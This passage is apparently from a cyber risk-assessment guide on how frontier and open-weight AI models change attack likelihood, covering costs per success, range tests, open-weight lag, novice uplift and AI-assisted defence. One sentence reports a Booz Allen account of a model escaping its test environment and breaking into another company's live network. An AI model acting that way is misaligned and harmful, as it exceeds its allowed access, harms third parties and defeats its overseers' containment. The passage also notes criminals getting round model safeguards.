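On Zero Energy every completed run succeeded, so the cost per attempt and the cost per success were the same. If only one real attempt in 20 succeeded, $168 per attempt would become $3,360 per success. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimates that an experienced security tester in the UK charges $125 to $190 an hour, so $3,360 would buy 18 to 27 hours of human work. The model could therefore succeed far less often in real attempts than in the test and still cost no more per success than a few days of an expert's time.

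In April 2026, Bowley used those rates to argue that a human was cheaper than Mythos Preview. The model's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones implied a cost of $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A person who needed 14 hours would cost $1,750 to $2,625. With AISI's own estimate of 20 hours, the person would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved a much better defended network for about a twentieth of Bowley's figure, so an assessor who had accepted the April comparison would have needed to drop it before the end of the year.

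The cost of a success depends on both the price of each attempt and how often attempts succeed. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. At those prices, a success costs less on average with DeepSeek V4-Pro only if it succeeds at least one seventy-first as often as Opus 4.6.

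These prices cover only the use of the model. In a break-even calculation, $168 replaces the cost of the expert's labour, but the attacker's other costs, such as supervision and collecting the money, stay the same. With labour this cheap, those other costs may make up most of the cost of an attack.

### Tests on real software

Ranges are built for testing, so a model might do well on them and still fail against products that companies use. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite checks this with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware that has no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

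| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, which suggests that the people who set the difficulty levels could not predict very well which challenges would be hard for a model. An assessor should therefore be wary of assuming a product is safe because experts consider it difficult to attack. The score of zero at the top difficulty level is still informative, and Irregular concludes that the model's ability did not extend to fully hardened targets.

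During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Installing updates promptly does not protect against a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. These findings therefore provide evidence, missing from Zero Energy, about how likely an attacker is to break into an organisation that exposes such software to the internet. However, Irregular had switched off a protective layer in the browser it tested, so the flaw the model found there would not be enough to take over a normally configured browser.

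Irregular also ran multi-stage scenarios, in which GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On isolated tasks, both models were already near the maximum in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. This is a small set of tasks from one company, which worked with OpenAI, but it bears on the stage that Zero Energy left out. The results give no reason to think that the newer model is better at avoiding detection, and so no reason yet to value a good monitoring team less.

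### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the cyber ability of its models against thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a model needs before release. A model meets the top threshold, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High", one level lower. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

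Its evidence included assessments led by human experts, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. Irregular, however, found that the model could not defeat fully hardened targets. Both findings can be correct, because the targets were different and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly the part about carrying out a new attack from start to finish. The setup error weakens that support somewhat, because a complete attack includes getting in.

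The rating doesn't include a success rate, cost or number of attackers, so planners cannot use it to work out how much to change a likelihood. It is more useful as a reason to look for the evidence behind it and to revisit any estimate that assumes AI cannot carry out attacks on hardened systems unaided. Because of the rating, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's release and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, which temporarily limits how many people can use them.

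Some sceptics doubt that such results matter much in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating a benchmark score as a forecast of disaster. It is a weaker objection to revising an estimate of the likelihood of attack, because an organisation's chance of a break-in could double without producing anything the public would call a catastrophe.

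### What each kind of result justifies

| Result | What an assessor can reasonably change | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on isolated tasks | Stop assuming that an attacker with access to the model lacks that particular skill | Success probability of a whole attack |
| Rapid growth in AISI's task length | Review the estimate more often than once a year | The size of any increase in likelihood |
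| The Last Ones solved in some attempts | For a weakly defended network, raise the chance that low-skilled attackers reach their goal once inside | Any change for well-defended networks |
| Zero Energy solved in every completed run | Make the same change for well-configured networks, and lower the labour cost of an attempt | Chance of getting in, and chance that defenders stop the attack |
| Unknown flaws found in real products | Raise the chance of getting in where the organisation exposes similar products | Any change for products of other kinds |
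| No improvement in evasion | Keep the existing estimate of how often a good security team stops an attack | Whether the organisation's own team is that good |
| A "Critical" rating from the developer | Reopen estimates that rule out unaided AI attacks on hardened systems | Every number in the estimate |

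## Estimating how many attackers can use the capability

Very few people today can do what AISI did when it ran GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards on Zero Energy. To become an active attacker, a person has to get access to a capable model, afford to run it, know enough to direct it, want to attack someone, and have a way to gain from the attack. Each requirement excludes some of the people who meet the earlier ones, and those who meet all five are the "capable and willing actors" in the formula for the yearly rate of successful attacks.

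One way to estimate how many attackers can use the capability is to start with a large population and multiply by the share that passes each filter, but this gives a very wide range. If each of the five shares could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about 12 times too high or too low. With an estimate of 1,000 attackers, the true number could then be anywhere from about 90 to 12,000.

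It is usually better to start from an older estimate and add the newcomers:

attackers now = attackers before + people newly able to attack × share of them who are willing × share of those with a way to gain

Suppose 300 attackers were already carrying out one kind of attack, and a new model makes it possible for another 100,000 people. If 1 in 200 of them is willing and 1 in 5 of those can profit, the model adds 100 attackers, an increase of a third. If 1 in 50 is willing, it adds 400, and the total more than doubles. The assessor has to estimate these shares for the newcomers specifically. Many of the people who most wanted to attack will have found a way before AI could help, so willingness among the newcomers is probably lower.

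### Access to a capable model

| Route | Who can get in | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted release | People and organisations the developer has approved | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | Refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts |
| Illicitly resold account | Anyone who finds a seller | Close the account, if the developer notices |
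| Open-weight model | Anyone with the computing power to run it, or the money to rent it | Almost nothing |

Vetting keeps the number of users small and gives each of them something to lose. Public release reaches far more people, and safeguards reduce misuse but don't fully prevent it. A resold account gets around vetting because the developer checked the original holder, not the buyer. However, the developer still runs the model and can cut off the buyer during an attack, so a resold account suits a quick attack better than one that takes months.

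Developers have the least control over open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Even if a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse, users can often undo the training, and nobody can recall the copies. The access filter therefore excludes almost no attackers from using these models, and organisations are protected only to the extent that the models are less capable than the best closed ones.

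### How far open-weight models trail

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 isolated tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones, then looking for the closed model with the most similar results.

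| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Isolated tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 months |

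AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The evidence that the lag has shrunk is stronger for isolated skills than for whole attacks. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests whole attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best of its time. AISI gives results from cyber ranges less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

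Epoch AI used a different measure, an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An assessor who wants a single figure for the lag could reasonably use six months.

A single estimate of a model's lag hides large differences between skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by AISI and its US counterpart on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, a multi-step test, in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which implies a lag of about five months.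 But when the testers asked it to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency judges that comparable ability will likely reach open models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would also put an open-weight equivalent in 2027, between March and June. The old ten-month lag would put it in September.

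The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the NCSC relies on AISI's measurements of the lag. AISI also warns that its July results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the NCSC is using "likely" as the probability yardstick defines it, the chance is 55% to 75%, so a plan should also allow for no such model appearing by the end of 2027.

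### The price of running it

Almost anyone, including a hobbyist, could afford to attempt a single attack. A full-length run at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation would buy 21 runs. If Kimi K3 cost about the same and its true success rate on such a network were 10%, 21 runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. However, its price may well be different, and its 1 success in 10 attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

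Price matters more to an attacker who wants to attack many organisations. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 for a typical success on Zero Energy. At that price, attacking 10,000 companies would cost $1.7 million, more than the budget of an OC3 operation. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 per run, it would cost about $12,000, only slightly more than an OC2 budget. The cheaper model would fail far more often, but an attacker can tolerate that when targeting thousands of weakly defended companies. A fall in price therefore mostly raises the number of attempts per attacker. An assessor who also counts it as a large increase in the number of attackers will probably count the same effect twice.

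### The skill still needed to direct it

In *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues report the best recent experiment on people attacking with AI help. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One member of each pair could use an AI coding tool running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could use no language model. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Security experts graded every proven result from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine.

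The people with AI proved more weaknesses on more machines, and more of them reached the internal network, but someone without AI had the highest individual score. When the researchers let the same model work alone for the same time, it did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. That was only one run with a fairly cheap model, but it suggests that the people were contributing something the model lacked. The people using AI also had to stay involved. They intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight and a half minutes per person, though some of these interventions only approved what the model had proposed.

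Yu and colleagues compared people with and without AI rather than novices with experts, a comparison for which there is less evidence. They summarise a study by Basque and colleagues of people working out what a program does without its source code, which found that the benefit of AI varied with expertise and that unreliable answers could cancel out the benefit. That study combined a survey of 153 people with two contest-style challenges, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), and its default model was GPT-4o, which is now very old. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a beginner with no experience of penetration testing through hacking contests and found that AI made it easier to get started, but an assessor cannot estimate from one learner how far the average beginner would get.

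Novices gained more in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people with little or no laboratory experience up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks. Those with language models did much better than those without, and on several tests they beat the experts' scores. However, they often did worse than the models did alone, unlike in the hacking experiment, where people improved the models' performance.

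The difference suggests that the number of attackers to count depends on how much help the model needs. While a model needs frequent correction, the estimate should include only people with some professional experience. Once it does better without a novice's help, a novice's best strategy is to leave it to work, and the estimate should include everyone who can set it up and give it a target. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help on Zero Energy. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's live network. Booz Allen has a commercial interest because it sells cyber security services, but the incident is still hard to reconcile with the idea that an intrusion always needs a skilled operator.

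In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. The newer results make that judgement look too cautious for unmonitored networks, but it may still hold for networks with a good security team, since Zero Energy had no such team.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 85% said human involvement would be necessary even if AI were technically able to do the whole job. Some of their reasons do not apply to criminals. A hired tester must stay within the systems the client has agreed to and report accurately, while a criminal can accept a tool that goes beyond its intended targets or produces exaggerated reports, as long as it sometimes works.

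People with little technical skill have already used AI to commit cybercrime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package and apparently could not have built it without the company's model. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers exploited weak passwords, found no new flaws, and tended to move on when they met better defences. These cases show that low-skilled people can now do damage on a scale that used to require more skill or more people, but not how common such people are, because companies publish the cases they notice and find remarkable.

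Yu and colleagues also observed that people who used the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network. Attempts by a hundred novices using one popular model are therefore not independent. If the first ten fail against an organisation, the other ninety will probably fail too, and if the first succeeds, many of the others could.

### Intent and a way to profit

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals, but highly likely to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale. An assessor should therefore not assume that willingness to attack grows in step with access to the software. It might grow a little, because some people who would never spend years learning to hack would try an attack that takes an evening.

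Many people who are willing to attack still don't, because they have no way to profit from it. People who attack for a cause or out of anger don't need to profit, so this filter excludes them only if the attack wouldn't achieve what they want.

Criminal services can get customers past several filters at once. In 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service. This would help novices "from a low base", mostly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The seller would supply the model, the computing and much of the skill, so the buyer would need only a motive, the fee and a way to benefit from the attack. The ransomware seller in Anthropic's report shows how this might work. Where such a service exists, its number of customers is a better guide to how many attackers can use the capability than the number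 of people who could run a model themselves.

### New attackers or busier old ones

People who agree that AI will increase attacks still disagree about who will carry them out. Some expect mainly new attackers, because skill was what amateurs lacked most and models now supply it. The cases from Anthropic and Amazon support this view, as does the prospect of open-weight models that need no expert to direct them. Others expect mainly more attacks by existing attackers, who already have the motive, the means of collecting money and the experience to correct a model when it goes wrong. Booz Allen lists two examples at the top of the scale: a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and reported attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026 by suspected Chinese actors using autonomous tools.

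The evidence for 2026 better supports the second view. Existing attackers could use AI as soon as it became useful, while novices had to wait for models that needed little correction, and safeguards still restrict the most capable of those models. This could change during 2027 if open-weight models become as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some evidence would help show whether AI mainly adds attackers or mainly makes existing ones busier. If it mainly adds attackers, more of the people police identify should have no history of cyber crime, and attacks should jump soon after the release of a capable open-weight model. The average success rate might also fall, because beginners would make more of the attempts. If AI mainly makes existing attackers busier, the number of victims per known group should rise and the list of groups should change little. Counting attacks alone cannot distinguish the two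 cases. Counting attackers is also getting harder, because one person running a hundred copies of a model can look like a hundred people.

How much the answer matters depends on the organisation. Suppose a small firm faces 2.5 attempts a year by novices, who succeed 1% of the time, and 0.25 by professional criminals, who succeed 10% of the time. A power grid operator faces 20 attempts by novices, who succeed once in 20,000, and 0.5 by state teams, who succeed 4% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, and they give the following rates of successful attacks per year:

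| | At present | Five times as many novices | Professionals or state teams five times as busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Power grid operator | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.101 |

The small firm's rate triples in both cases, so it can revise its estimate without knowing which side is right. It should improve the basic defences that stop beginners and lead professionals to choose other targets. For the grid operator, five times as many novices would shorten the average interval between successful attacks from 48 years to 40, while five times as much activity by state teams would shorten it to 10. It should therefore watch what a few states are doing much more closely than how many amateurs have downloaded a model.

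That advice holds only while novices almost never succeed against the grid. If AI raised their chance of success from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500, a fivefold increase in the number of novices would bring their successful attacks to 0.2 a year, twice as many as the busier state teams. A grid operator should check whether novices would almost never succeed at its own weakest sites, especially as the NCSC expects AI to increase the threat to poorly secured industrial equipment.

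### Who can do what now and within a year

The table below gives estimates as of 5 December 2026, which are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements. Each row describes attackers by their own people and money, before any help from AI. The last column compares the number of active attackers in December 2027 with the number now.

| Attackers' own level | December 2026 | By December 2027 | Active attackers |
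|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with days and $1,000 | Can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, with an open-weight model | About even odds of being able to do the same on a well-configured network that nobody is watching | 2 to 5 times as many |
| OC2: one professional with weeks and $10,000 | Can attack many weakly defended organisations at once | Likely to match what an OC3 team does today against organisations without round-the-clock monitoring | 1.5 to 3 times as many |
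| OC3: ten professionals with months and $1 million | Can break into many well-configured companies and use AI to run more operations at once | Highly likely to run several times as many operations, with a realistic possibility of regularly using previously unknown flaws | Up to 1.5 times as many |
| OC4: a leading state-sponsored group | Can run largely automated intrusions against several government bodies | Highly likely to pursue many more targets at once | About the same |
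| OC5: a top-priority operation by a leading state | Can probably defeat almost any single target | Likely to pursue more targets, with little change in which ones it can defeat | About the same |

The "even odds" for OC1 come from multiplying two estimates. If the chance that an open-weight model reaches the level of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027 is 55% to 75%, and the chance that amateurs can then run it well enough is about 80%, the combined chance is 44% to 60%. The ranges in the last column are much less certain. Confidence in them is low because they rest mostly on guesses about how many newcomers are willing and able to profit. Confidence is also low for OC5, because the most capable states reveal very little about what they can do.

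An open-weight model that solved Zero Energy would be a reason to revise the OC1 and OC2 rows the same week. If none has solved it by the end of June 2027, seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, open-weight models probably lag further behind in this kind of ability than AISI measured, and the forecasts for those rows should move to later dates.

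## Allowing for defenders who use AI too

Defenders can use much the same AI models as attackers, and can use them to find and fix weaknesses first. If serious attempts against an organisation quadruple but each is only a quarter as likely to succeed as before, the yearly rate of successful attacks stays the same. An assessor who raises the estimates for attackers in the formula but leaves those for defences unchanged may therefore overestimate the likelihood of a successful attack. The same objection applies to some published models of AI risk.

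### What each defensive use changes

The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three ways defenders can use AI. Together, these uses can lower each of the three chances that make up the success probability.

| Defensive use | Example | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | A model searches the organisation's own code for flaws, and staff fix them | Chance of getting in and chance of reaching the goal |
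| Detection and investigation | A model sorts thousands of alerts and picks out the few that look like an intruder | Chance that nobody stops the attack in time |
| Mitigation and response | Software disconnects an infected computer without waiting for a person | The same chance, and the impact if the attack succeeds |

None of these directly reduces the number of attackers. Hardening can lower an organisation's share of attempts, because criminals looking for easy victims may move on to someone else. That helps the organisation but not its sector, and it doesn't help against an attacker who is targeting that organisation specifically.

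The experienced criminals in the earlier example succeed in 6% of attempts, so at 0.5 attempts a year they succeed 0.03 times a year. If attempts rise to 2 a year, the organisation can keep successes at 0.03 a year by halving both the chance that the criminals get in and the chance that nobody stops the attack. Improvements at different stages multiply, so the organisation doesn't need a fourfold improvement at any one stage.

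### Whether AI favours attack or defence

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, published by the NCSC in September 2026, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. ("Agentic" AI works out and carries out the steps towards a goal by itself.) *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's reasoning. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives attackers the kind of clear signal of success that automated tools do well with. Defenders often get no such signal, because a quiet month could mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked.

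Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may set the attacker back very little, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad update can cut off remote access for staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Suppose automated response software takes 1,000 actions a year, and one in 500 wrongly shuts down something important, causing two outages a year. If the software prevents an average of one successful attack every ten years, it is worth having only if an outage costs less than a twentieth as much as a successful attack. The NCSC suggests judging each use of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence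 for human analysts.

Other obstacles are organisational. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of the NCSC's examples, such as finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing on a time to install updates, and getting approval for a firewall change that might break something. A better model doesn't remove any of these.

Chismon's argument is weaker when applied to finding flaws. A model that reads a copy of the source code can't take down the live system. A tester can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it, so the defender gets the same clear signal as the attacker. The argument is strong again when someone has to install the fix.

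Six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in its 2026 annual review. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or operate the environment and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. They also know where the valuable data is and can move it, whereas an intruder has to find it. But the NCSC adds that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

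The two positions mostly concern different periods. Chismon describes what defenders can do now, and says organisations can't yet rely on agentic defence, which will take time and research to build. The review describes an advantage that defenders can keep if they invest. Keeping it means overcoming the same obstacles Chismon describes, since someone has to find the money and approve the changes. But the review implies that defenders are already ahead, while Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. They can both be right if owning the network gives defenders an advantage that many don't use.

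Chismon's view is the better guide for an estimate that covers the next year. An assessor should count only defences that are already working or that have a budget and a start date within the year. For example, the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, but a company should not lower its estimate on that basis until the agents are running on its own network. The review's view matters more for a five-year plan, where the assessor could make one forecast with the investment and one without it.

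CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations also warned in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Some of the signatories sell security tools and gain if customers hurry, but their warning is consistent with both NCSC positions.

### What defenders have found with AI

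Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at the launch of the annual review in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. These totals show that software makers are removing weaknesses very quickly and that their customers have far more updates to install. They don't separate serious flaws from minor ones or show how many remain.

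The UK government's Project DROMOS used AI to search government software for weaknesses. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, in which teams from nine government organisations spent a month scanning code that the government had already published. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Other protections already covered some of the weaknesses, but one that they didn't cover could have let an outsider run programs on a machine that handled automated tasks for a key digital service. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings.

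The project later moved into live government environments, where the NCSC says it found hundreds of potential issues, some of them critical. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports 1,352 findings from two pilots covering 548 code repositories in 18 departments. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the work, but it has not said how many findings were serious, so an assessor can't use the total to work out how much to lower an attack's probability of success.

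The £13,000 doesn't include staff time, which was the main constraint. The models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and every fix still had to go through the departments' usual process. This supports what Chismon says about people and approvals.

The low price helps attackers too, since anyone could have scanned the same public code for a similar amount. The Coordination Centre also reports that, with a good setup, many models slightly behind the frontier do about as well as the best ones at scanning code. So the lag of open-weight models probably protects defenders less against code scanning than against attacks on whole networks.

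The pilots may also have missed many flaws. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that a researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws, although these may have been in code the pilots didn't cover.

### From a fix to an installed fix

A fix protects only the organisations that install it. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws that a model could find, its maker fixes 800, and attackers independently find 100 of the 1,000 at random. About 20 of the attackers' flaws would still work against a customer who has installed every fix, and about 80 would work against a customer who has installed a quarter of the fixes.

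A quarter is a realistic figure. The US telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches. Its 2026 edition covers how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. CyberScoop reports that these organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations did fix, so the typical flaw stays open for longer.

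Attackers, meanwhile, are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to "mere hours", according to Verizon, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Attackers can be that fast but usually aren't, and they never exploit most flaws. But an organisation can't know in advance which flaws they will choose.

The number of days an organisation is open to attack through a known flaw is roughly the time it takes to install the fix minus the time attackers need after the fix comes out:

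| Time attackers need | Fix installed in 3 days | Fix installed in 32 days | Fix installed in 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 0 days | 18 days | 29 days |
| A few hours | About 3 days | About 32 days | About 43 days |

When attackers needed two months, an organisation that took 43 days was as safe from this kind of attack as one that took three days. Now that attackers may need only hours, the slower organisation is open to attack for about 14 times as long as the faster one.

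IT Brew reports that the median organisation also had more urgent flaws to fix, with 11 from the catalogue in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If attackers can use each flaw immediately, an organisation with 11 flaws a year, each open for 32 days, has an average of about one open at any time. With 16 flaws a year, each open for 43 days, it has an average of nearly two. The true averages are probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the organisation eventually fixes every flaw.

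The figures for all known flaws follow the same pattern. According to Security Point Break (2026), organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from about 17% to 12%. Some of that rise may come from more thorough scanning. The figures also predate the 2026 surge in patches, which has probably made the backlog larger.

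### Why a sector average misleads

Cheap AI tools and many new fixes help organisations that can act on them. Those that can't are worse off than if the fixes had never come out, because attackers can study a fix to learn about the flaw. Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’* reports that the NCSC has warned of a "digital divide". Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named* quotes a later NCSC post making a similar point, that AI "will amplify both strengths and weaknesses".

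In the hypothetical example below, two organisations start with the same defences. One improves them and the other leaves them unchanged, while attackers become more numerous and more capable.

| | Both, a year ago | Keeps pace | Falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching the goal once inside | 60% | 60% | 80% |
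| Chance that nobody stops the attack in time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Success probability | 6% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 3% | 3% | 21% |

If half the organisations in a sector keep pace and half fall behind, the average rate is 0.135 successful attacks a year. That is 4.5 times the true rate for those that keep pace and little more than half the true rate for those that fall behind. If only one in ten falls behind, the average is 0.051, less than a quarter of the true rate for the weak organisations. The average therefore understates the rate for weak organisations most when they are rare in their sector.

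Using the average can lead both organisations to make bad decisions. Suppose a successful attack costs $2 million, and a new control would halve the rate of successful attacks. The control is worth $30,000 a year to the organisation that keeps pace and $240,000 to the one that falls behind, but both would value it at $135,000 if they used the 0.135 average. The first would then buy the control at $100,000 a year, which is more than it is worth to them, and the second would turn it down at $200,000, which is less than it is worth to them.

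### Placing an organisation on the range

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) covers most of what an assessor needs to check, including how quickly the organisation installs updates, what it exposes to the internet, how it manages suppliers, and how well it monitors its network. The thresholds below are judgements based on the evidence above, not official standards.

| What to check | Keeping pace | Falling behind | Factor affected |
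|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent fixes on systems that face the internet | Installed within three days on nearly every system | A month or more, or nobody knows | Chance of getting in |
| Systems that outsiders can reach | A complete list, with a reason for each | No reliable list | Chance of getting in |
| Suppliers' software and open-source components | Staff can tell within a day whether a new flaw affects them | Staff wait for the supplier to tell them | Chance of getting in |
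| Backlog of known flaws | Shrinking | Growing | Chances of getting in and of reaching the goal |
| Monitoring | Someone can remove an intruder within five hours, day or night | Office hours only | Chance that nobody stops the attack |
| Emergency decisions | A named person can approve an update or shutdown immediately | Approval waits for a regular meeting | Chances of getting in and that nobody stops the attack |

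The five-hour limit is based on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range. For the other rows, records are better evidence than written policy. An assessor can ask for the installation dates of the last ten urgent fixes and look at the slowest system as well as the typical one.

The UK government asks companies to make cyber security a board-level responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and require Cyber Essentials, a basic security certification, across their supply chains. These steps are easy to check, and an organisation that has taken none of them is probably towards the weaker end of the range. Taking all three is less reliable evidence that an organisation is strong, because none of them shows how quickly it installs fixes or removes intruders.

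Rating the organisation separately on each factor is better than giving it one overall grade. Suppose a company installs fixes quickly but has weak internal defences and monitors its network only in office hours. With the figures from the example, an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking in, then reaches the goal 80% of the time, and nobody intervenes 50% of the time. Each attempt therefore has a 4% chance of success, and two attempts a year give an expected 0.08 successful attacks a year. Better monitoring could halve that rate, which an overall grade of "average" would not show.

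Even the best organisation shouldn't estimate its chance of a break-in as close to zero. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, partly because flaws not yet known to the software's maker can be hard to prevent and detect. An organisation's place on the range also depends on how many fixes it needs, not only on how many it installs. If it installed 30% more fixes this year but needed 78% more, as in Verizon's totals, it moved towards the weaker end.

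## Checking the estimate against recorded attacks

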